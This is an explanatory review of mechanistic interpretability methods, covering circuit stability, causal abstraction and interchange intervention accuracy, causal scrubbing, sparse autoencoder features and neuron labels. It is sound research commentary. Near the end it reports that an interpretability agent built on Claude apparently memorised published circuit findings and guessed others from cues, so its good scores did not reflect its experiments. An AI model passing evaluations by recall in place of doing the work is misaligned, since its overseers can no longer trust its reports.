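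Méloux and colleagues also resampled their prompts 100 times and repeated the whole search each time. Across three models and three tasks, the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.56. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum overlap for calling a circuit stable.

They stress that instability does not prove non-identifiability. More prompts would reduce sampling noise, but no number of prompts would determine whether ACDC should keep *a* or *b* in the OR network. Conversely, a search that always visits *a* first would return the same circuit every time, but that stability would not make the circuit unique.

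Researchers also can't identify the mechanism by choosing the circuit with the best score. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, ran four discovery methods 30 times each on several tasks and often got 30 different circuits. They then compared pairs of equal-sized circuits on four tasks in pretrained models. In 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score reproduced fewer of the model's answers on new prompts. It did worse by an average of only about 1 to 2 percentage points in those pairs, so the scores can still be useful for rejecting bad circuits.

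### An early attempt at formal tests

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) proposes three statistical tests for a single, self-contained circuit. The circuit and the full model should outperform each other equally often. When the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should no longer track the full model's. Each edge in the circuit should affect performance more than edges added at random.

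Two circuits that researchers built into small networks by hand passed all three tests. Of four circuits found in trained models, the induction circuit passed two tests and the circuit for documenting Python functions passed one. The IOI circuit and the circuit for predicting a later year passed none, although both were far better than random circuits.

The ideals behind these tests can conflict when a network has redundant routes. In the OR network, edge a alone reproduces the behaviour, but if it is removed, edge b still produces it. Removing both edges eliminates the behaviour, but in a circuit that contains both, either edge is unnecessary while the other is present. No circuit satisfies all three ideals, even though we know exactly how this network works. A proposed circuit may therefore fail the tests because the model has redundant routes rather than because the circuit is wrong.

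### "A circuit", "a family of circuits" and "the circuit"

Before claiming to have found a circuit, researchers need to show that one set of edges reproduces the behaviour on new prompts when a stated ablation cuts all the other edges. The set should also do better than random sets of the same size. The copying circuits in the four larger Pythia models meet this standard, but a 10-edge circuit that does no better than guessing between two names does not. Meeting the standard doesn't show whether other circuits would do as well or whether the intact model relies on this one.

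To call the results a family of circuits, researchers need to repeat the search with different prompts and, for ACDC, different visiting orders. Each circuit should pass the same test and also work on the prompts used to find the others. Researchers can then test the edges that most of the circuits share, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did. They should put circuits found with different ablations or readouts in separate families.

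Finding a family of circuits does not show that the model has several independent routes. If it had two, removing one from the intact model should leave the other able to do the task, and removing both should make the model fail. Removing any one of the Pythia circuits stopped copying almost completely, so those experiments provide no evidence of a second complete route.

Researchers can justify calling a circuit "the circuit" when someone built the network to run a known program, or when the network is small enough to test every candidate, although exhaustive searches of tiny networks have often found many that fit. In a pretrained model, they can at least exclude the proposed core and search again. When Chen and colleagues excluded their three-edge core, the circuits they found for IOI as a whole were only 52% accurate. But when they searched separately for each of the two orders in which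 the names can appear, they found accurate circuits that used none of the three edges, so only circuits that had to handle both orders needed the core.

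## Can experiments pick out the algorithm a network runs?

A circuit shows which components a task depends on and how they connect, but not what procedure they carry out. Two researchers could agree on every edge of the IOI circuit and still disagree about what each head computes. An algorithmic claim adds intermediate steps, such as "first check whether the two shapes match", and assigns each step to a place in the network. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such a claim is true.

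### Causal abstraction

The researcher starts with a high-level algorithm, which is a set of variables and a rule for computing each one from earlier ones. A map then translates the network's activations into values of those variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the central requirement as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm and τ is the map. The index i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm, and Run gives all the resulting values. Intervening on the network and then translating must therefore give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm.

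Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that psychologists use to test abstract reasoning in children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and should answer yes if both pairs match, meaning each contains two identical objects, or if neither does. A natural algorithm stores whether the first pair matches in a variable B₁ and whether the second matches in B₂, then outputs yes if B₁ = B₂. If a network runs this algorithm, changing the activations that hold B₁ from "same" to "different" should reverse the answer, whatever objects are in the pairs.

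### Scoring a proposed algorithm

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how well an algorithm passes such tests. The researcher patches the activations assigned to one variable from a source input into a run on a base input. The same swap in the algorithm gives a predicted output. Then

IIA = (number of base-source pairs with matching outputs) / (number of pairs)

Consider a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Its hidden unit p is 1 if at least one input is 1, its hidden unit q is 1 if both are, and the output is 1 if p = 1 and q = 0. We can compare two algorithms, each with one intermediate variable V:

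- **Algorithm A** sets V to 1 if at least one input is 1, and outputs 1 if V = 1 and the inputs are not both 1.
- **Algorithm B** copies the first input into V, and outputs 1 if V differs from the second input.

Both compute XOR correctly. Suppose each researcher proposes that p holds V. With base 00 and source 01, the patched network has p = 1 and q = 0, so it outputs 1. Algorithm A also outputs 1. Algorithm B takes V = 0 from the source, compares it with the base's second input, which is 0, and outputs 0. The table gives the results for all 16 pairs.

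| Source | Network's output for bases 00, 01, 10, 11 | Algorithm B's output | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2 |
| 01 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 3 |
| 11 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 3 |

Algorithm B's IIA is 9/16, or about 0.56, while algorithm A's is 1. Four of algorithm B's nine matches come from pairs where the base and source are the same, so the patch changes nothing. Algorithm B matches on only 5 of the other 12 pairs. An IIA somewhat above one half can therefore be weak evidence that a network runs an algorithm.

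### Every explanation of a tiny network

An IIA of 1 would identify the algorithm a network runs if only one algorithm could achieve that score. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is so in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by training networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. In their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each learned XOR.

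They searched in two ways. In the first, they ran every possible circuit as its own network and kept those that always gave the right answer. For each one, they listed every way to label its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fitted the activations. In the second, they started with an algorithm and looked for neurons that matched its variables with an IIA of 1.

| Result for the XOR network | Count |
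|---|---|
| Circuits with perfect accuracy | 85 |
| Average interpretations per circuit | 535.8 |
| Interpretations in total | 45,543 |
| Algorithms tested for alignment | 2 |
| Perfect alignments of those algorithms with neurons | 159 |

Both algorithms had perfect alignments, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

Méloux and colleagues then trained many networks on simple logic gates, with hidden layers two to five neurons wide. As width increased, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one interpretation. The counts of interpretations are too low, because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

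Training to a much lower error only slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted. Adding noise to the training inputs nearly halved the average number of circuits, from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000.

### How different are the explanations?

Some of these explanations differ only in notation. Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas on a second XOR network and found that four aligned perfectly, with 12 such alignments in total. One of the four is "not both, and at least one", and another is "not (both or neither)", which is the same formula rewritten. The two align with the same neurons and differ only in which activations count as 1 and which as 0. The other two formulas are related in the same way, so the four formulas give only two distinct explanations.

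Other explanations make different predictions, which a further experiment could test. One circuit in this network has 24 interpretations, and the first two differ only in the final gate. If r and s are the two neurons that feed the output, one interpretation computes the output as "not r" and the other as "s and not r". These rules give different outputs only when r and s are both 0, which no input produces. But r is 0 on input 01 and s is 0 on input 11, so a researcher could run the network on 11 and replace r with its value from 01. The first rule predicts an output of 1, and the second an output of 0. The search kept both interpretations because it compared gates only on combinations of values that ordinary inputs produce. It is unclear how many of the 45,543 interpretations of the main network would pass tests like this one.

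The alignments are stronger evidence of non-uniqueness because Méloux and colleagues tested them by intervening. In the second network, the formula "not both, and at least one" fitted in two ways, with different neurons recording whether at least one input was 1. Renaming can't resolve this difference in the variable's location.

### From tiny networks to large ones

One counterexample refutes the claim that perfect accuracy or perfect IIA guarantees a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that anyone who relies on this guarantee in a large model therefore needs a reason why it holds there.

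These counts do not carry over to networks trained on language. XOR has only four inputs on which a wrong algorithm could fail, whereas a language task has a practically unlimited number. Networks that must do more may also have fewer rival explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size on one to six logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell between one and four gates, then showed no clear change. But a larger network has far more places where a variable could be represented, and in these experiments the number of explanations grew quickly with network size.

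Méloux and colleagues checked one larger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't enumerate the circuits in its early layers, which had up to 128 neurons, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. If the early layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. This result concerns circuits rather than algorithms, as does the finding that repeated searches of language models return different circuits. For algorithms in large models, the map is a more serious difficulty.

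### Maps that fit any algorithm

In the XOR example, the map read V directly from one unit. Trained networks usually spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers transform a layer's activations into new coordinates, patch some of those coordinates, and transform the result back. In distributed alignment search, the transformation is a rotation. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the task with two pairs, no sets of neurons matched the natural algorithm's variables, but rotating the activations revealed those variables.

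The definition of causal abstraction does not require the transformation to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible function is allowed, every algorithm for a task fits every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
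- Every layer has activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The fit covers all interventions that copy in values from other runs, which are the ones researchers normally use.

The proof works because each activation comes from only one input, so a complicated enough map can compute any variable's value from the activation and put it in its own coordinate. After a patch, the inverse map has to convert the new coordinates back into an activation. The researcher can define the map so that this activation makes the network produce the output the algorithm requires, and the third condition ensures that such an activation exists. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network only turns the chosen activation into an answer.

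This result does not apply to the small XOR network, because the network violates the second condition. Inputs 01 and 10 both give p = 1 and q = 0, so any map must treat them alike as sources, but algorithm B requires different outputs for them. No map from this hidden layer can give algorithm B an IIA of 1. Algorithms can rarely be ruled out this cleanly in real models. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely keeps all its inputs distinct, ignoring rounding.

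Their experiments show that researchers can find such maps in practice. They trained a small network on the task with two pairs and compared rotation-like linear maps with a flexible map built from a reversible neural network. With linear maps, the IIA of the natural algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the variables are easier to find in earlier layers. With flexible maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer, so where the variables seem easiest to find depends on the choice of map. The most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80% even when the network's weights were random.

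They also tested a single-variable algorithm for IOI on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The variable records whether the first or second person named is the giver. Flexible maps reached an IIA of 100% in untrained models of every size. The 410M model started to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map fitted the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage they tested, including before training. The theorem doesn't cover models that can't do the task, because they break its fifth condition.

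Two results show that fitting a map is not always easy. In the task with two pairs, an algorithm that begins by copying the whole first object scored only about 50% with every map tested, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their flexible map was too small. In a further IOI experiment, they trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, and the IIA was low. The map had learned something about particular names instead of a general way to read off their order.

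### What could justify restricting the map?

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued in the late 1980s and early 1990s that almost any physical system implements almost any computation if we can choose the mapping between them freely enough. Geiger and colleagues accept a version of this conclusion. They propose a minimal sense of "implement" that allows any reversible map, because a researcher can use any such map to control the network in terms of the algorithm's variables.

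Concluding from this that the network runs the algorithm seems too generous. The researcher can control an untrained Pythia model's answers only because a second network, the map, has learned which activations lead to which answers. The researcher could get the same control by working out the answer separately and inserting an activation that produces it. Few people would then conclude that the untrained model was running an IOI algorithm.

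Geiger and colleagues require more of an explanation than of an implementation. People usually want to know how a system will behave on untried inputs or after further training. Suppose a child solves the two-pair task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by the variables B₁ and B₂. We then expect the child to succeed with arrows pointing up and down as well. The explanation supports that prediction only if the child's own processing of arrows puts the right value in B₂. A map that fits the original examples by an elaborate lookup gives no reason to expect this.

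This makes the choice of map partly an empirical matter. Linear maps have some support. Attention heads and MLPs begin by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix (after normalisation), so later components can easily read a variable stored along a few directions. Geiger and colleagues cite experiments in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would handle new versions of a task, such as a price comparison with the currency changed to Turkish lira. They know of no variable with a non-linear representation in a large pretrained language model. But researchers have mostly looked with linear tools, and small recurrent networks do have non-linear representations. In one, a vector's direction encodes which symbol appeared, and its length encodes the symbol's position.

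Using only linear maps is no guarantee either. The experiments with MLP directions in GPT-2 Small showed that a search over linear directions can find one that works through a dormant pathway. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes gave an IIA higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even these maps can learn part of the task. They recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the variable is encoded linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers who trained classifiers to read information from activations debated the same question without settling it.

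Their experiments nevertheless suggest two checks. The first is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network as a control. If the score is just as high, it is not evidence of what training produced. The flexible IOI maps failed this check. The second is to test the map on names, objects or numbers that were not used to fit it, and a learned map failed this one. Passing both checks would not prove that a map is the right one, but it would rule out the most obvious ways in which the map, rather than the network, could be responsible for a high score.

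### Causal scrubbing

IIA tests whether changing a variable has the predicted effect. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests predictions that some changes should have no effect. Suppose a researcher thinks a component registers only whether a number in the input is at least 3. On an input containing 5, replacing the component's activation with its value on an input containing 8 should then make no difference, because both numbers are at least 3. Causal scrubbing makes all such replacements throughout the network, and applies resample ablation to components that are irrelevant under the hypothesis. It then compares the average loss (the error on the task) with the intact model's. A large increase counts against the hypothesis.

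*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) tests causal scrubbing on small programs whose workings are known. One program adds four digits in the order ((x₀ + x₁) + x₂) + x₃. All 24 orders give the same total, but causal scrubbing could tell the right one from every wrong one except the order that swaps x₀ and x₁, which leaves the first sum unchanged. If a researcher thinks the first step computes x₃ + x₂, the method can replace that step's value with its value on another input that has the same x₃ + x₂ but a different x₀ + x₁. This changes the total, which wouldn't happen if the hypothesis were right.

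In another example, causal scrubbing failed to distinguish between two procedures. A program takes two whole numbers from 1 to 9, x₀ and x₁, and checks whether 1/x₀ < 1/x₁. The hypothesis is that it checks whether x₀ > x₁, which always gives the same answer. Both the correct description and the hypothesis had a loss of 0 after scrubbing, compared with 0.49 for shuffled labels. The hypothesis treats the whole program as one step, so the method only swaps inputs that give the same answer.

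Splitting the hypothesis into smaller steps, as with the sum, would not fix this for the reciprocals, though one reader notes in a comment on the post that it would distinguish two sorting methods with different intermediate results. Suppose the refined hypothesis is that one component holds x₀, another holds x₁, and a third compares them. The first component really holds 1/x₀, but two inputs have the same x₀ exactly when they have the same 1/x₀, so every permitted replacement leaves the activation unchanged. Causal scrubbing depends only on which inputs a step treats as equivalent, so it can't distinguish two ways of encoding the same information.

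A different intervention can distinguish the two procedures. We can set the first component halfway between its values for x₀ = 1 and x₀ = 9, with x₁ = 3. If the component held x₀, the midpoint would be 5, and the output would be "true" because 5 > 3. With reciprocals, the midpoint is 5/9, and the output is "false" because 5/9 is not less than 1/3. New inputs also separate the procedures. When x₀ = 2 and x₁ = −1, x₀ is greater than x₁, but 1/x₀ is not less than 1/x₁. Someone who had accepted the simpler description would therefore predict the wrong output for this negative value of x₁.

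Causal scrubbing can also pass a hypothesis that gets the program's outputs wrong. In another example, the correct answer is the sum of a list whose last entry is either 1 or −1, but the program's answer is always 2 too high, so its average error is 2. The false hypothesis is that the program ignores the last entry, so the method replaces that entry with 1 or −1 at random. Half the time this changes nothing and the error stays at 2. A quarter of the time the error falls to 0, and a quarter of the time it rises to 4, so the average is still 2. Comparing the outputs case by case would reveal that the hypothesis is false.

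The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* defends the use of averages on the grounds that matching every output would force researchers to explain random noise in the model. That is reasonable for a claim only about average performance, but a change in individual outputs is evidence against a claim about the algorithm, even when the errors cancel out in the average.

### How much detail an algorithmic claim can have

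An algorithmic claim is testable if it specifies its variables, the activations that hold them and the kind of map allowed between activations and variables. For example, no intervention can refute the claim "The network computes XOR by checking whether at least one input is 1" until someone specifies where the network stores the result of that check. Once a researcher specifies that the result is stored in p, a single patch can refute the claim.

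The named variables also set the level of detail. If an algorithm names no variables inside its "sort the list" step, every sorting method is in the same equivalence class. To claim that the network uses a particular method, a researcher has to name intermediate results that other methods would not produce and find activations that hold them. Two algorithms with different levels of detail can both be correct. A network that stores B₁ and B₂ separately also fits a coarser algorithm that stores only B₁ and does the rest in one step, so perfect IIA for the coarser algorithm is not evidence against the finer one.

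The linear maps for the trained 410M Pythia model support a fairly coarse claim. On IOI sentences with familiar names, some directions in the middle layer work almost like a variable that records which of the two people is giving something. The algorithm being tested has no variables for the steps the model takes to work this out from the words, so even a perfect IIA would not show what those steps are.

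## How precisely can the meaning of a neuron or feature be named?

To test whether a model implements an algorithm, researchers decide in advance what a variable means and then look for activations that represent it. Much interpretability work instead starts with a unit inside the model. Researchers look at the texts that activate the unit and give it a name, such as "legal text". The name is a mechanistic claim, and like other such claims it can be too broad or too narrow, since the unit might respond only to contracts or to any formal document.

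Neurons were the first candidates for such units, but many seem to respond to several unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity. One explanation is superposition, which the post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes as a network representing more features than it has neurons by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. The features have to be sparse (few active at once), or they would interfere with each other. If this explanation is right, the units worth naming are directions, which researchers first have to find.

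### How a unit gets its label

Researchers usually look for these directions with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rebuilds a model's activations from a small number of learned directions. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write it as

f = σ(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Here x is the activation and x̂ is the reconstruction. The entries of f are called latents, or features. Each column of W₂ is a direction, and the matching latent is the amount of that direction in the reconstruction. The function σ keeps the latents at zero or above. Training minimises

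‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

where S is a penalty for having many active latents and λ is its weight. The researcher chooses the number of latents, which is called the dictionary size.

An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of latents, so researchers have a language model read passages that strongly activate a latent and write a label describing what they have in common. Heap, Lawson and colleagues describe three ways to score a label in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). In simulation, a model uses the label to predict the latent's value on each token. In detection, it uses the label to pick out the passages that contain activating tokens. In fuzzing, it is given passages with some tokens marked and uses the label to judge which markings are correct.

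A label such as "legal text" can express three different claims:

- **Prediction:** the unit is active on legal text and rarely on anything else.
- **Effect:** when the unit is active, it changes the output in a way that fits the label, for example by making legal terms more likely.
- **Part of the network:** the unit belongs to the network's own computation and is not a product of the method that found it.

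All three scores test only prediction, and a label can predict well without describing the neuron's effect. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" both when the prompt is about the password cracker John the Ripper and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention John. Because the inputs look unrelated, someone who looked only at them might call the neuron polysemantic, although its effect is the same in both cases.

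### Features that depend on dictionary size

If autoencoders found the network's own parts, the features they find should not depend on how many latents the researcher chooses. Leask and colleagues tested this with eight autoencoders, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, trained on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small.

Leask and colleagues copied latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some reduced the reconstruction error, so they carried information that the smaller autoencoder had missed. Others increased the error because the smaller autoencoder already represented their information, which was then counted twice. The latents that reduced the error were mostly those whose direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller autoencoder, so the researchers used 0.7 as a cutoff. They chose 0.4 for a different model, Gemma 2 2B. Any count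 of missing latents therefore depends partly on the cutoff.

Larger dictionaries also contain features that seem to be combinations of simpler ones. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, and its activation for a blue square is the blue direction plus the square direction. An autoencoder with six latents can rebuild this activation from two of them, but an autoencoder with a latent for each of the nine combinations can rebuild it just as well from one. If each active latent adds λ to the loss, the loss is 2λ for the first autoencoder and λ for the second. Training therefore favours a "blue square" latent, even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

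Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in GPT-2 Small by training a second autoencoder on the directions the first learned. It split a latent for Einstein into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The parts resembled latents from smaller autoencoders.

GPT-2 may still have a separate representation of Einstein. A network could store one in a direction close to those for scientists and Germany because it is useful to treat Einstein like other members of both groups. We can't determine this from a label's score, because the labels "blue square", "blue" and "square" can all predict their latents perfectly, and the dictionary with the combined latent gives the same reconstruction as the one with separate latents.

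An intervention could help show whether later layers read colour and shape separately. If they do, the effect of adding both directions should equal the sum of their separate effects, at least for small changes. A special response to blue squares would show up as a difference from that sum. Comparing such effects between autoencoders also requires matching the strength of the interventions. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a unique set of basic features exists, and suggest choosing the dictionary size that best suits the task.

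### Good labels for untrained networks

Heap and colleagues asked whether good labels show that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights, then had a language model label 100 latents from each autoencoder. In many settings, the labels for latents from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding with new random noise every time the token appeared, and the scores fell to about chance.

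The labels for the random networks may have been correct. Each word still has a consistent embedding in a random network, so a latent can respond to one particular word and a label can correctly name that word. The label can then predict when the latent activates, even though the network has learned nothing.

The features of trained and random networks differed in a way that the label scores did not capture. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In random networks, it was generally lower and did not show this rise. Label scores separated trained from random networks better in the smallest Pythia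 models, and earlier work had found a clear difference in a one-layer transformer.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses results like these to argue that researchers should treat explanations as statistical estimates. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had not corrected for the number of comparisons.

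The paper distinguishes four problems, and a correction like that would not solve all of them. An estimate can be noisy, every explanation under consideration may fit badly, several incompatible explanations may fit equally well, or the researchers may have measured something other than what they claim. An example of the last is using a label's score as evidence of what a model learned in training.

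The paper proposes comparing each finding with results from networks that lack the mechanism, such as randomised copies. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The paper notes that many such comparisons take little compute, but this one takes more for autoencoders because each random copy needs a separate autoencoder. Researchers can also keep the trained embeddings and randomise everything else, to check whether a feature was already present in the embeddings. The paper exempts exploratory work, which would include labels used only to decide what to test next.

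A feature that passes this comparison may still depend on dictionary size. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends permitting fewer explanations when too many fit the data, for instance by preferring simpler ones. But sparsity is already a preference for simpler explanations, and in the example with colours and shapes it makes the larger autoencoder learn the wrong features.

### The case for naming neurons directly

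In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can understand most neurons without an autoencoder. He had earlier helped gather the evidence for the opposite view. A famous example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape common to both.

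Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with later improvements to its architecture, without changing its size or training data, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He concludes that flaws in the architecture, rather than superposition, had made the neurons look tangled. When he made the network smaller, its neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, instead of mixing unrelated ones.

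For language models, he estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

These figures depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He sees this as one job with an offshoot, but someone else might count two. Another neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and steam engines, so the right label depends on whether it has to cover the weak responses too. Cammarata warns against relying on the exact percentage and cares more about why different things share a neuron. But a broader definition of "one job" raises the percentage by allowing coarser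 labels.

The 90% estimate is mainly evidence for prediction, because it concerns whether a short description fits the inputs that activate a neuron. Neurons also have an advantage on the third claim, because they are real parts of the network. The network applies its activation function to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons' coordinates would generally change the output, unlike a rotation of the residual stream. A neuron may still not be the unit in which the network represents a concept, because later components can read combinations of many neurons.

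*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, tested neuron labels more formally in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. AI agents ran experiments on neurons and described them. Given a description, a judge model was 95% accurate at telling passages that activate the neuron from random text. This is good evidence that a label is roughly right, but weaker evidence that it is precise. For example, the label "legal text" would distinguish a neuron's passages from random text even if the neuron responded only to contracts.

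Two other tests were more demanding. The agents used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, so the labels were useful beyond the examples they were based on. Tigges and colleagues also had a model use a neuron's label to predict its strong activations token by token, and these predictions recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. This shows that the label captures much of when the neuron matters, but not that the neuron's effect fits the label, because the effect depends on the vector the neuron adds to the residual stream, which the label did not have to predict.

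To study effects, Tigges and colleagues traced which components drive each neuron and which use its output. Most neurons had one function, or one that mattered far more than the others, though they acknowledge that some are polysemantic. They also set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on each token. This raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, so labels based on strong activations may cover most of what the neurons do.

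### How far the argument carries

The sparsity result comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on LessWrong, measured how many neurons 23 models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, the share of neurons needed fell with model size, but the number rose. Across the Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number grew from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even with a perfect label for every neuron, explaining one prediction by the largest Gemma 3 model at this level of accuracy would take hundreds of thousands of labels.

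The 92.2% figure also leaves out an expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues did not ablate. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. The reply leaves testing the claim that 90% of poles have one main job to a planned later study.

Results from mixture-of-experts models may not apply to other models. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee found that neurons in experts were consistently less polysemantic than neurons in ordinary MLPs, and that the gap was wider when the router used a smaller share of the experts. Cammarata, however, reports that the two kinds of model look roughly similar, and his 90% estimate comes from a model without experts.

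A label could predict a neuron's activity on ordinary text but fail on gibberish, jailbreaks or patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests testing labels on these. If a label is meant to hold for all text, such tests would be more informative than further tests on ordinary text.

Other researchers doubted that the essay changes much. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds it interesting but not a significant update. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Cammarata acknowledged that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

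Shone and Dunlap provide the most direct support for claims about neurons' effects. Judging neurons by what they contribute to the output, they found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did, though such control does not by itself show what a model represents. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. One of those neurons can therefore be named, but naming it does not identify where the model stores the fact.

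### When an AI agent describes a circuit

Labels for the parts of a circuit are more ambitious, because they describe a component's role in a task. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to write such labels and tested it on six published circuit analyses, including two of IOI. For each component, the agent proposed hypotheses, ran patching experiments, examined attention patterns and revised its account, using about 14 tool calls on average.

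Another model scored each description by matching it to one of the roles that human researchers had reported for that circuit. The agent looked competitive with the experts by this measure. But each circuit had only two to seven roles, so a random guess would be right 14% to 50% of the time, and a vague description could get a full score if it was closer to the right role than to the others.

A simpler system that gave Claude a fixed set of experimental results and asked for a description in one pass did about as well as the agent, so the agent's freedom to design experiments added little to its score. Claude also showed signs of having memorised the published findings for at least one task, and it could guess others from superficial cues. A correct description was therefore poor evidence that the agent had worked out the role from its experiments.

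The experts' descriptions were not always right either. Earlier researchers had called head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent did not consistently find that pattern. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 examples of general text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent could lose marks for reporting this accurately, because its answer would disagree with the published label.

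Haklay and colleagues propose an evaluation that needs no published answer. It tests whether components are functionally interchangeable, since if two heads have the same role, one should be able to replace the other. This can test whether the agent has grouped components correctly, but it is a weaker test of the labels the agent gives them. For example, two heads that attend to the previous token only when it is a name might be interchangeable, but "previous-token head" would be too broad a label for both.

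## How is the resolution of a test measured and improved?

Haklay and colleagues checked a supposed previous-token head on 150 text examples and found that it attended most to the previous token in 42% of them. If the examples are independent, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from 31% to 53%. This is precise enough to reject the claim that the head nearly always attends to the previous token, but telling whether it does so more than half the time would take more examples. A test's resolution also depends on what researchers compare the result with and which output they measure, and more examples can't make up for a poor choice of either.

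### How many prompts a score needs

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats the score from an intervention experiment as an estimate of an average:

θ = E[Y(X, I)]

X is an input and I is an intervention, each drawn from its own stated distribution. Y is the result of one trial, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the quantity to be estimated is its average, θ. In a patching experiment on IOI, X could be a pair of clean and corrupted sentences, I could be restoring a fixed set of heads, and Y could be the share of the clean logit difference that the patch recovers.

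If researchers choose the number of trials n in advance, a result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a number that is enough for any such score. To estimate θ to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, they need

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

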